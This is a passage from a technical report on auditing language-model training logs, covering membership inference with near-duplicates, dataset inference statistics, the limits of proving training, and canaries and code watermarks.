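To measure this, Liu and colleagues took 200 families of syndicated stories from CC-News, a public collection of news articles, and 100 control passages that had no near-duplicates. They removed identical copies, so every relative of a test passage differed from it at least slightly. They fine-tuned 128 reference models from Pythia-2.8B, half with the relatives in the data and half without. For each model, they decided at random whether to include each test passage itself.

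Without relatives in the training data, LiRA separated members from non-members almost perfectly, with an average AUC of about 0.995. Liu and colleagues set its thresholds for a 1% false positive rate under this condition, then applied them to models that had trained on a passage's relatives but not on the passage itself. LiRA classified 99.7% of these absent passages as members. A positive result was about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member when relatives were absent, but equally likely for both when they were present, so it could no longer show whether a model had trained on the exact passage.

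The controls suggest that the relatives caused this, not a badly set threshold. A simpler test, with one loss threshold for all passages and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, flagged 88% of the absent passages with relatives but only 1.2% of the absent controls. At the same nominal rate, Min-K% flagged 97% of the absent passages with relatives and Min-K%++ flagged 82%. The best score on Pythia, which compares the loss on a passage with the loss on paraphrases of it, still flagged 58%.

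A second experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the older GPT-2 model. It included 56 passages with natural near-duplicates and 32 controls. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate for the 56 passages rose from 1.4% without the near-duplicates to 81% with them, while the rate for the controls stayed at 1.9%.

These results come from fine-tuning on small datasets, where the tests work unusually well. The percentages probably don't carry over to a page that appeared once in a large model's pretraining data, where the same tests can barely detect the page itself. But pretraining data may contain hundreds of versions of a popular story, and their effects can add up. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. The AUC for detecting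 a sequence was 0.59 after one copy and 0.90 after ten identical copies. It was still 0.87 when they changed four tokens in every copy except the original.

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed families with a similarity of 0.8 or more from the news data and retrained the models. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the test still called 92% of absent passages members when their closest relative had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% when it was 0.7 to 0.8. In the 256-token example, a 0.8 cutoff would remove a copy with five scattered changes and keep one with six.

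### Calibrating against the logged family

An auditor can account for relatives by including them in the reference models' training data. When Liu and colleagues did this with the complete news families, LiRA identified 64% of the exact members at a measured false positive rate of 2%. So the exact text leaves a trace of its own, and the standard test fails because it doesn't separate that trace from the family's.

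Whether near-duplicates can stand in for an exact record seems to depend on what the model is learning to do. In image classifiers, near-duplicates almost entirely replaced the exact picture's effect, and the AUC for telling H₁₁ from H₀₁ was only 0.52. Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the same news texts in two ways. The AUC was 0.53 when the model learned to classify the texts and 1.00 when it learned to predict the next token. In next-token training, each further exposure to a sequence can lower its loss, even if the model has already trained on similar ones.

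Finding all of a passage's relatives is difficult. Liu and colleagues built reference models that included only some of the relatives of passages with eight in the training data. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% with one relative included, 19% with two and 6% with four. They conclude that this kind of calibration isn't practical on web data, because nobody can list every version of a text.

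A log makes the task easier because it is supposed to list every version the developer used. The auditor can search it for other versions of the Herald's story and train the reference models on those. Liu and colleagues count the 70% as errors because the exact passage was absent. But if a log listed one other version and the model had trained on eight, a positive would correctly indicate that something was missing, and on these figures the auditor would get a positive 70% of the time. If the log listed four of the eight, the chance would be 6%, barely above the false alarm rate.

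A positive result from this test means the model has had more exposure to the family than the log accounts for. It doesn't prove that the model trained on the Herald's version, because the developer might have used a third newspaper's copy or trained on the Courier's version more often than the log records.

An auditor without a list of relatives could raise the threshold until the test gives few false positives even in the family-only world. On the news data, this lowered the simple loss test's worst-case false positive rate from 88% to 5%. But it also lowered the test's power to detect exact members, from 34% to zero for those without relatives and from 99% to 17% for those with relatives.

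The family is much easier to detect. When the exact passage was absent, the AUC for detecting whether its relatives were in the news data was 0.98. On WikiText, a fixed threshold detected 88% of the families that were present, although its false positive rate was 11% instead of the intended 5%. So, at least for fine-tuning data, an auditor can often support a claim that the model trained on some version of a story. If the auditor detects a story and the log lists no version of it, that is good evidence of an omission.

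### The effect of rewording

Liu and colleagues also replaced the natural relatives in the news data with paraphrases that kept the facts but shared almost no five-token sequences with the original. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, the loss test then flagged 10% of the absent passages, compared with 88% for the natural relatives. So most of the false positives in this experiment came from shared wording rather than shared facts. If the test flagged the Herald's version, it would probably not be because the model had trained on a rival reporter's account of the same accident.

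This may change with heavier training or larger models. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned with several passes through the data, the AUC for detecting families of paraphrases was 0.89. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents and their altered versions, including translations, produce more similar gradients in larger and stronger models. Results from small models may therefore understate how much a large model's loss on a text depends on other accounts of the same facts.

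Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that rewording a text before training generally weakens membership tests. If a developer trained on a paraphrase of the Herald's story and left the paraphrase out of the log, a test of the original would probably miss the omission. If the developer did log the paraphrase, the log would correctly record the text used, but a search for the Herald's wording might not find the paraphrase.

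### Reciting a text the model never trained on

A model that continues the story word for word may not have trained on those lines. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting texts from the training data and retraining. They first trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each one the first 25 tokens of every training document, and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents.

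They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The researchers took a random sample of these, searched the original data, and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the effect with a different model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data.

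A much stricter filter deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens (a 5-gram) with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of all the training text, and the models could still complete about 1% of the sequences. Most of these were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that a model had composed a distinctive text by itself. A long and unpredictable recitation is therefore good evidence that the model trained on something very similar. But the weekly model might recite most of the Herald's story after training only on the Courier's, so a passage that appears only in the Herald's version would be better evidence that the model trained on that version.

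Ken Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could produce this effect deliberately. They took three short texts that were too recent for the models to have trained on, including part of a newspaper article, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. One method replaced tokens at varying positions with random ones, so that no version shared an n-gram (a run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length n) with the original. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word even when about half the tokens had been replaced. Randomly changing the capitalisation of letters also often worked, because it changes how the text divides into tokens.

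A developer could accurately list all 2,000 garbled versions in its log. An auditor who saw the model reproduce the original would find no n-gram match in the log and might wrongly report an omission. But anyone who read the archived copies would find them very odd, and the researchers could not produce the same effect deliberately with natural text.

An auditor can learn much less from a failed recitation than from a successful one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models don't memorise all their training data, and that a given method may fail to extract text that a model has memorised.

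### What the log and the audit should declare

The log should identify exact texts, since the developer knows which ones it used and the auditor needs them to train reference models. It should also record how many times the developer used each text, and give the source of any text that software reworded before training.

The log can also give near-duplicates a shared family label. Similarly, *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for preparing scanned books, looks for near-duplicates among 1.39 billion paragraphs and generally marks them instead of deleting them, so that later users can decide what to keep. A training log would need to state its similarity measure and cutoff, for instance a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 on five-token sequences. The auditor should agree to the cutoff before running any tests, because a lower cutoff makes it easier to dismiss a missing text as a near-duplicate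 of a listed one.

An auditor who relies on the model alone should normally report on families. The auditor can report that the model trained on at least one text within the stated similarity of the Herald's story and that the log lists none, or that the model's exposure seems greater than the listed versions explain. Yiyong Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors publish error rates for all four worlds and give no verdict on the exact record when they can't rule out near-duplicates.

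Judging by family would let a developer list one copy of each story and leave out the rest. This might matter little to an auditor who wants to know what the model learned, but it would matter to the Herald if its website had prohibited scraping. To settle which copy the developer used, Yiyong Liu and colleagues suggest using evidence outside the model, such as the training data itself, signed lists of its contents or system access logs. For the weekly model, a network operator's list could show whether the Herald's page was fetched, but not whether it was used in training.

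## Testing a whole collection and setting the false positive rate

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as an archive of a thousand articles. If training lowered the loss on each article very slightly, the change would be hard to detect in one article's score. It can be easier to detect in the archive's average, which also falls and varies much less than a single score.

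### How dataset inference works

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books. She gives a neutral examiner passages from the books (the suspect set) and passages from unpublished drafts (the held-out set). The examiner, who needs access to the model's loss, first splits each set into two halves, A and B.

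The examiner computes 52 membership scores for every passage in the A halves. Some, such as the loss, compression-normalised loss and Min-K%, use only the passage itself, while others compare its loss with the loss on an altered copy. The examiner then fits a linear model to find the weighted sum of scores that best separates suspect passages from held-out ones. The weights have to change with the type of text. For example, comparing a passage with a copy that had words swapped for synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts.

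The examiner applies the weights to the B halves, which gives one number per passage, and compares the two averages with a t-test. This gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets came from the same distribution and the model had trained on neither. The examiner needs fresh passages for this step because the weights will separate the A halves to some extent by chance.

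Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, using all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 records on each side, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and often below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 records. They also compared two halves of each part's validation data, which the models had not trained on, and got no false positives. This is encouraging, but a test with a 14% false positive rate would also give no false positives in 20 such checks about 5% of the time.

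### How much pooling helps

Suppose scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for members and non-members, and the members' average is d standard deviations higher. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.55 means d is about 0.18.

With n records on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. Dividing d by this gives the expected z, the number of standard errors between the averages:

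z = d√(n/2).

With 100 records on each side, z is about 1.3, which chance alone would often produce. With 1,000, it is about 4, which chance would produce only about once in 30,000 tests. The table shows how often the test would detect training at two false positive rates.

| Records on each side | Expected z | Power at 5% false positives | Power at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 35% | 3% |
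| 300 | 2.2 | 70% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 99% | 81% |

If the AUC were only 0.52, reaching a z of 4 would take about 6,300 records on each side. A large newspaper has published that many articles, but most authors have not written that many pieces.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt the p-values of 10⁻³⁰. With 1,000 records on each side, a p-value that small requires an AUC of about 0.64, but in Wang and colleagues' matched comparison on Pythia, no single score was significantly better than chance. Combining 52 scores may explain part of the higher AUC, but deduplication may also have made the Pile's validation set differ from its training data.

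Records from one source are also rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 records on each side are 20 passages from each of 50 articles, and the scores of passages from the same article have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of each average is then 2.9 times as large as it would be with independent records, and the expected z falls from 4.0 to 2.3. An auditor who ignores the correlation and aims for a 5% false positive rate will get about 17%.

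### The same result without any training

Differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with training can also produce a large z. Suppose a model trained on neither the Herald's published articles nor its unedited drafts, but its average loss is 2.41 on the articles and 2.50 on the drafts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The gap is 0.18 standard deviations, so comparing 1,000 pages from each group would give a z of about 4.

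A difference in style is more likely to cause a false positive when the sample is larger. A difference of only 0.05 standard deviations gives a z-score of 1.1 with 1,000 pages on each side, but 3.5 with 10,000.

Even a random split may not prevent the error. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled a single blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on one part, and ran dataset inference on two other parts that the model had not trained on. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with ten or more, so the test gave a false positive in every case. A classifier that used only the text separated the two parts with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.59. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each post having its own topic and vocabulary, and the difference between the parts tended to grow as they took more passages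 per post. This looks like the correlation problem above, since the test treats passages from the same post as independent.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports similar errors with benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, did not train it on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. With the test portions as held-out sets, dataset inference falsely indicated that models of all three sizes had been trained on both training portions.

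A blind classifier that counts words may miss mismatched data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, includes a version with a deliberate mismatch. In that version, the average date of the academic papers shifted by nearly nine years, but the measures of vocabulary changed by at most 0.03.

### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better scores would not solve this problem. They consider a data owner who wants to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer used her data. The argument has four premises:

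1. The owner must show that her test would rarely be positive if the model had not trained on her data, so she needs to know its false positive rate.
2. That rate is a probability over training runs. It is the share of models, trained in the same way but without her data, for which the test would be positive.
3. An outsider cannot train such models. She does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and she could not afford the computing power.
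4. No other comparison available to her gives the same rate.

They conclude that membership inference cannot prove that a developer trained on ordinary data. In symbols, the rate in premise 2 is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained on D without x],

where x is the owner's data, D the rest of the training data, f the model, T the score, and S the range of scores that count as positive.

Most of the paper defends premise 4. The definition of the false positive rate keeps the text fixed and varies the model. An obvious substitute is to test one model on other texts it did not train on, but this varies the text instead. Suppose that models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training, and always have a loss of 1 on other articles they did not train on. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would produce no false positives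 on the other articles but would have a 50% false positive rate on this one.

Choosing the text at random solves that problem. If the owner draws x at random from a set of N equally likely texts, and the model does not depend on her choice, then the probability that x has one of the k lowest losses is at most k/N for any model. Real articles rarely meet these conditions. Articles from after the model's training cutoff cover different events from earlier articles. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can only test a short period, and the developer may have last scraped the website a year earlier.

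Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues recommend, are a flawed comparison because a final version usually differs in quality from a draft and because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on the books, would still have a lower loss on the version with Harry Potter, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that it had trained on the books.

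The argument seems right for an owner who works alone and needs proof. Someone who only wants to decide where to investigate next needs only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also accept three kinds of evidence as sound: planted random strings, watermarks (statistical patterns the owner adds to her wording before publishing), and long, unpredictable passages that the model reproduces word for word.

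### What changes when the developer cooperates

Premises 1 and 2 apply equally to a log audit, but premise 3 may not. A log is supposed to list all of D, so an auditor can train models on exactly what it lists and measure their scores on the candidate. If the log is accurate, these are the models that, according to premise 3, an outsider can't train. They also avoid the Harry Potter problem, because the log would list the Wikipedia and fan pages. Repeating a large model's full training run is still prohibitively expensive, but repeating a fine-tuning stage may be affordable.

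Withholding entries at random takes far fewer resources and makes premise 4 false for the logged data. Suppose the weekly model's software selects 21,000 documents one week, and the auditor uses random numbers to choose 1,000 of them to leave out of training. The auditor later compares these with 1,000 documents drawn at random from the 20,000 in the log. The two groups don't differ systematically in style, date or quality. Other websites were equally likely to quote documents from either group, so the effects of publication also balance out.

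The auditor can set the false positive rate by randomly reshuffling the "logged" and "withheld" labels among the documents. If the model trained on neither group, the real division is one of many equally likely divisions. The auditor computes the difference in average scores for the real division and for, say, 9,999 random ones. If the model trained on neither group, the real difference has at most a 1% chance of being among the largest 100, by the same reasoning as the k/N rule. This works even when passages have correlated scores, as long as the auditor keeps each document's passages together.

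*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs to medical trials. Retraining many models, each with or without a randomly chosen record, is like a randomised trial. Withholding many records from one training run is like a randomised trial with interference, because including one record changes the model and therefore the other records' scores, much as one person's vaccination protects others. Testing a finished model against whatever non-members are available is like an observational study, where the groups may have differed from the start.

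Even and colleagues prove that a single run can give an accurate estimate of the average effect of training if changing one record barely changes the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that this stability does not hold for neural networks in general. The reshuffling test does not need it, because it tests only whether training had any effect.

The auditor can also use the design that Wang and colleagues applied to Pythia, in which documents scheduled for training after a checkpoint serve as the held-out set, so the developer does not have to give up any data. The auditor must randomize the document order before training, because a developer that recorded the order afterward could arrange it to suit the scores.

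*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also uses training order as evidence. One of its tests compares a model trained on the examples in their recorded order with several trained on reshuffled orders, and measures how unusual the first model's score is on the text being examined. Exact p-values would require retraining many models, so the paper reports approximate ones.

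These comparisons all use averages, so they can confirm that the developer used most of a logged collection but can't find a few false entries in it. If 20% of the logged documents were false entries, the expected z in the 1,000-document example would fall only from 4.0 to 3.2. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), whose method needs only a model's text output, makes an exception for developers that trained on less than half of a collection. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the two groups would have similar scores whether the model had trained on neither or secretly on both.

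### When there is no matching held-out set

An auditor who has only a mismatched held-out set can try to correct it by reweighting the non-members. Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate, from the text alone, the probability π that a text belongs with the members, and give each non-member a weight of π/(1 − π). A non-member with a π of 0.75 counts as three texts, and one with a π of 0.25 counts as a third of one.

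The correction was tested on a small Pythia model fine-tuned on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the loss test had an AUC above 0.95. The correction reduced this to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden titles. The correction works by reweighting non-members, so some of them must resemble each type of member. It can't be used if no held-out article resembles the suspect ones. It also needs a classifier that captures every relevant difference between members and non-members.

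Zhao and colleagues instead generate the held-out set. They cut the suspect documents into passages of up to 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model on some of them. This model then writes new endings for the remaining passages. The real endings form the suspect set, and the synthetic endings form the held-out set. A text classifier could distinguish GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC for distinguishing the synthetic endings from the real ones was only 0.522.

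An AUC of 0.522 is still too much bias for the ordinary test. By the earlier formula, with 1,000 texts on each side, it gives an expected z of 1.7, just above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the membership scores differed as much as the texts, about half of all tests would give false positives. When Zhao and colleagues ran dataset inference with synthetic endings and no further correction, they got a false positive with a p-value below 0.001.

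They correct for this by training two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores. If the audited model trained on the real endings, the second classifier should do better than the first. For the blogger's posts, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 when the model had trained on the posts (p = 0.01), and from 0.538 to 0.539 when it had not (p = 0.13).

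This assumes that the text classifier detects every sign of machine writing that affects the scores. Zhao and colleagues use a small two-layer classifier, and a large audited model may well be more sensitive to these signs. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that the effect on scores can be large. On Wikipedia text, the loss test had an AUC of 0.66 when humans had written the non-members. The AUC was 0.20 when Llama 3.1 had written them, so the machine-written texts usually looked more like training data than the real training data did.

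Bias that makes the held-out texts look like members would normally hide training. But a linear model can give a score a negative weight, which turns the same bias into a false positive. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by requiring all the weights to be positive.

Their full method correctly classified both members and non-members from 16 parts of the Pile at a p-value threshold of 0.05. They state that all p-values for non-members were above 0.1, but their table has four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would be false positives at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used.

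The synthetic method did worse in an independent test by Zarzecki and colleagues, who used 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile. It detected none of the 16 cases in which a Pythia model had trained on the data, and flagged 4 of the 16 in which the model had not. They used longer endings than Zhao and colleagues, which may have made the synthetic text easier to recognise. With Zhao and colleagues' own synthetic sets, made by a generator trained on far more text, the method produced no false positives but still detected only 7 of the 16 cases of training. It therefore seems unsuitable for a small archive, and even for a large one, a negative result is only weak evidence that the model did not train on the data.

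### Confirming a logged collection and accusing a developer

When an auditor tests a collection that the log lists, a false positive leaves a false entry undetected, and a false negative makes an accurate log look suspect. False negatives may be common. Zarzecki and colleagues ran ordinary dataset inference on seven medical language models and a set of medical exam questions, and it missed the training data every time. After a negative result, the auditor should therefore examine the archived copies and the training software more closely before anyone calls the entries false. Since the developer is cooperating, the auditor can also withhold more entries next time and repeat the test.

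When the collection is missing from the log, a positive result amounts to an accusation that the developer trained on it without logging it, and a false positive could expose an honest developer to a lawsuit or a fine. The auditor has no randomly withheld entries for comparison, because the developer denies having had the collection. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore applies in full unless the auditor can afford to retrain the model on the logged data.

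The choice of false positive rate also depends on the number of accusers. Suppose 200 publishers each submit 1,000 articles, the developer secretly used four of the archives, and the AUC is 0.55. At a 5% false positive rate, the auditor would identify all four but also falsely accuse the developer about ten times. At 0.1%, the auditor would identify about three of the four and expect only 0.2 false accusations. But if 20 of the other publishers supplied held-out drafts that differed in style by 0.18 standard deviations, about 16 of those publishers would get false positives even at the 0.1% rate.

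*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) controls the expected share of false identifications among the records the auditor selects, which is a more useful quantity for accusations. It calibrates the selection with confirmed non-members, so an auditor looking for omissions would still need non-members that match the candidates.

The person who supplies the held-out set may also want a particular result. Zhao and colleagues warn that an author could provide held-out text of a different kind to falsely accuse a developer. A developer trying to confirm a false log entry could similarly bias the test by withholding unusually difficult documents. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the withheld documents at random, but it is too late to do that for an author's old drafts.

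## Canaries and naturally occurring random strings

An author can't go back and choose her old drafts at random, but she can add a random string, called a canary, to the next text she publishes so that she can later recognise a model trained on it. Suppose the Herald generates 100 strings of 80 random characters, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of a web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. The other 99 strings serve as the held-out set. They match the canary in length, style and date because all 100 were generated together and the canary was picked at random.

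The random draw also meets the condition for the k/N rule of Zhang and colleagues. If the model never trained on the canary, the canary has a 1% chance of having the lowest loss of the 100 strings.

### The rank test

The auditor measures the model's loss on all N strings and ranks them, starting with 1 for the lowest. The p-value is the canary's rank divided by N.

Researchers sometimes report the result as exposure, which *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) gives as log₂(N) − log₂(rank). With 100 strings, a canary ranked 1st has an exposure of 6.6, and one ranked 50th has an exposure of 1. Each additional unit of exposure halves the p-value.

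A single canary ranked among 100 strings can't give a p-value below 1%. The auditor can lower that limit by generating more comparison strings, even after training, as long as they come from the same generator as the canary.

The auditor can also use more canaries. Suppose the Herald places 20, each drawn from its own set of 100. If the model trained on none of them, the chance that no canary comes first in its set is 0.99 to the power 20, or 81.8%. The chance that exactly one comes first is 16.5%, and that exactly two do is 1.6%. The chance that three or more come first is about 0.1%.

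The test can work even if each canary leaves only a weak trace. If training raises each canary's chance of ranking first from 1% to 15%, at least three of the 20 will rank first about 60% of the time. But the 20 draws must be independent. If the Herald puts the same string on 20 pages, it has one canary with 20 copies, and the auditor gets only one rank.

The draw must also come before training, and somebody other than the Herald should be able to confirm that it did. Otherwise, a publisher could falsely accuse a developer by testing 100 strings on the finished model, picking the one with the lowest loss, and claiming to have published it years ago. The auditor can prevent this by making the draws itself or by keeping a dated copy of every canary and its alternatives.

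### Canaries in logged and unlogged sources

Canaries in sources that the log lists can confirm that the developer used those sources and measure the test's power. Suppose 40 websites in the weekly model's log carry canaries, and the auditor detects 24 of them. If the log is accurate, the power is about 60% per source, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. Without such a measurement, the auditor can't judge how strongly a negative result for another source suggests that the developer didn't use it.

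A low detection rate could mean either that the test is weak or that many of the entries are false. To tell which, the auditor needs some canaries in documents that the developer definitely used, such as ones the auditor watched the software load. The developer also shouldn't know which logged documents carry canaries, since it could train on those and skip the rest. Even with these precautions, a few false entries will go unnoticed, because if the developer had skipped 10% of the marked sources, the expected number of detections would fall only from 24 to about 22.

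Canaries can expose omissions if they are placed in sources that, according to the log, the developer did not use. The auditor still needs candidates, but can prepare them before anyone suspects an omission. The Herald prohibits scraping, so its pages shouldn't appear in the weekly model's training data. If the Herald's canary ranks first among 20,000 strings and no logged document contains it, the auditor has strong evidence of an omission.

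The chance of catching a developer this way depends on how many sources carry canaries. If c is the share of sources with canaries, p is the power for each marked source, and the developer trains on m unlogged sources chosen at random, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − cp)^m.

If 20% of sources contain canaries and the test has a power of 0.6, each unlogged source has a 12% chance of being detected. With five unlogged sources, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%.

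| Sources with canaries | Power per marked source | Chance of detection, 5 unlogged sources | Chance of detection, 20 unlogged sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 14% | 46% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 47% | 92% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 83% | 99.9% |

If only 20% of sources carried canaries, even a perfect test would miss a developer with five unlogged sources about a third of the time. Persuading more publishers to add canaries would help more than improving the test.

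A negative result can put an upper limit on the number of unlogged sources. At 20% coverage and a power of 0.6, training on 24 unlogged sources would produce at least one detection about 95% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the developer used fewer than 24 unlogged sources of the kind the auditor marked. This limit doesn't cover private messages or pirated novels if no such source could have carried a canary. It also assumes that the developer didn't avoid marked sources and treated the unlogged data much like the logged data the auditor used to measure power. A developer that used each hidden document once but repeated the logged ones would be harder to catch than the calculation suggests.

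Testing more sources requires a stricter threshold, as in the earlier example with 200 publishers. If 200 sources carry canaries, keeping an honest developer's chance of any false accusation to 1% requires a false positive rate of about 0.00005 per source. A source with a single canary would then be flagged only if that canary ranked first among 20,000 strings. The power of 0.6 has to hold at that threshold.

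### How many copies a canary needs

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch competitors who copied their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They used another language model to write the traps, put a different one in each of several thousand public-domain books, and repeated it up to 1,000 times within the book. As non-members, they used traps generated the same way but kept out of the training data. The table shows the AUC of their best score, which divides the model's loss on a trap by another model's loss on it.

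| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The traps did better than two earlier membership inference methods, which had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524 on whole books without traps. But only the longest trap (100 tokens) with the most copies (1,000) had much effect. Those copies add 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the collection had 98,000, so they would roughly double its length, which no novelist would accept. A newspaper could spread hidden copies across its website, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a widely used type of web crawler collects invisible text from a page.

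Traps with less predictable wording were easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least. This favours purely random strings, which are as unpredictable as text can be.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used random strings and a proper rank test. They appended one random string to many documents, trained a model, and compared its loss on that string with its losses on other strings from the same generator. With a training set of 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the test up to about 200 documents and made little difference after that. Longer strings continued to help, because the average loss over many random characters varies less from one string to another.

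Wei and colleagues then looked for naturally occurring random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens. They used hashes, which look like random strings of digits and letters and which programmers often paste into forum posts. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same format. At a false positive rate of 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times. One 128-character hash with only 12 occurrences had a loss ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two others with many occurrences showed only weak signs of memorization, apparently because most of the copies were in a single document, so the model trained on them in fewer separate steps.

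Ninety copies of a hash were enough for detection in BLOOM, while 100 copies of a trap were barely detectable in CroissantLLM. Differences between the models and the strings may explain this. BLOOM has over 100 times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as much text, and its hashes were less predictable than the traps and probably more spread out. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that more training data made a canary harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters but had little effect in one with 410 million. An auditor therefore can't apply the number of copies from either paper to a new model, and has to estimate it using canaries in the logged sources.

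### A different mark in every document

Repeating a string makes it easier for a developer to find and remove. The alternative is to make a small random choice in each document and pool the results, so that no string has to appear twice.

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes a method in which the data owner makes two slightly different versions of each item, publishes one at random, and keeps the other secret. The auditor later counts how often a membership score favours the published version. If the model did not train on the data, each comparison is like a fair coin toss, so the count follows a binomial distribution. With 100 items, a count of 59 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

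Comparing two versions of the same text also removes most of the difference between easy and hard texts. Huang and colleagues add a sequential procedure that lets the auditor query a few pairs at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without exceeding the chosen false positive rate. They report that the framework worked on image classifiers and larger models, including the language model Llama 2.

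Two versions give the auditor little information per document, because even the best possible result would occur by chance half the time. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 versions. It is designed for computer code, where renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does. A separate code model proposes 100 names to which it assigns about equal probability at a given point in the file. The owner picks one at random and publishes the file with that name. Long files can hold several marks, at most one for every 100 lines.

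To test a model, the auditor ranks the published name among the 100 at each mark and adds up the ranks. If the model did not train on the code, each rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to m, where m is the number of names, so the sum over n marks averages n(m + 1)/2. With 30 marks and 100 names, that average is 1,515. A sum of about 1,255 or less, which means an average rank of about 42 or less instead of 50.5, would occur by chance 5% of the time.

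Qu and colleagues tested this on models with up to 6 billion parameters, each trained with two passes through a collection of public code. In the main comparison, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a false positive rate of 5%, RepoMark detected 92.4% of the marked repositories (collections of files for one project). The framework of Huang and colleagues detected 53.8% using the same kind of renaming. Dataset inference, which doesn't use marks, detected 18.7%, even with a threshold set using known non-members, which a real auditor wouldn't have. RepoMark's detection rate rose with repository size, from 73.8% for repositories with ten files to 100% for those with 50 or more.

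Summing the ranks also keeps evidence that counting only first places discards. Suppose that 20 books each contain 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, and that the scores follow the same normal curves as in the earlier dataset inference example. With an AUC of 0.748, each trap would rank first among 100 about 8% of the time, so requiring at least three of the 20 traps to rank first would detect training a little over 20% of the time. Summing the ranks would detect it about 80% of the time at the same false positive rate of 0.1%.

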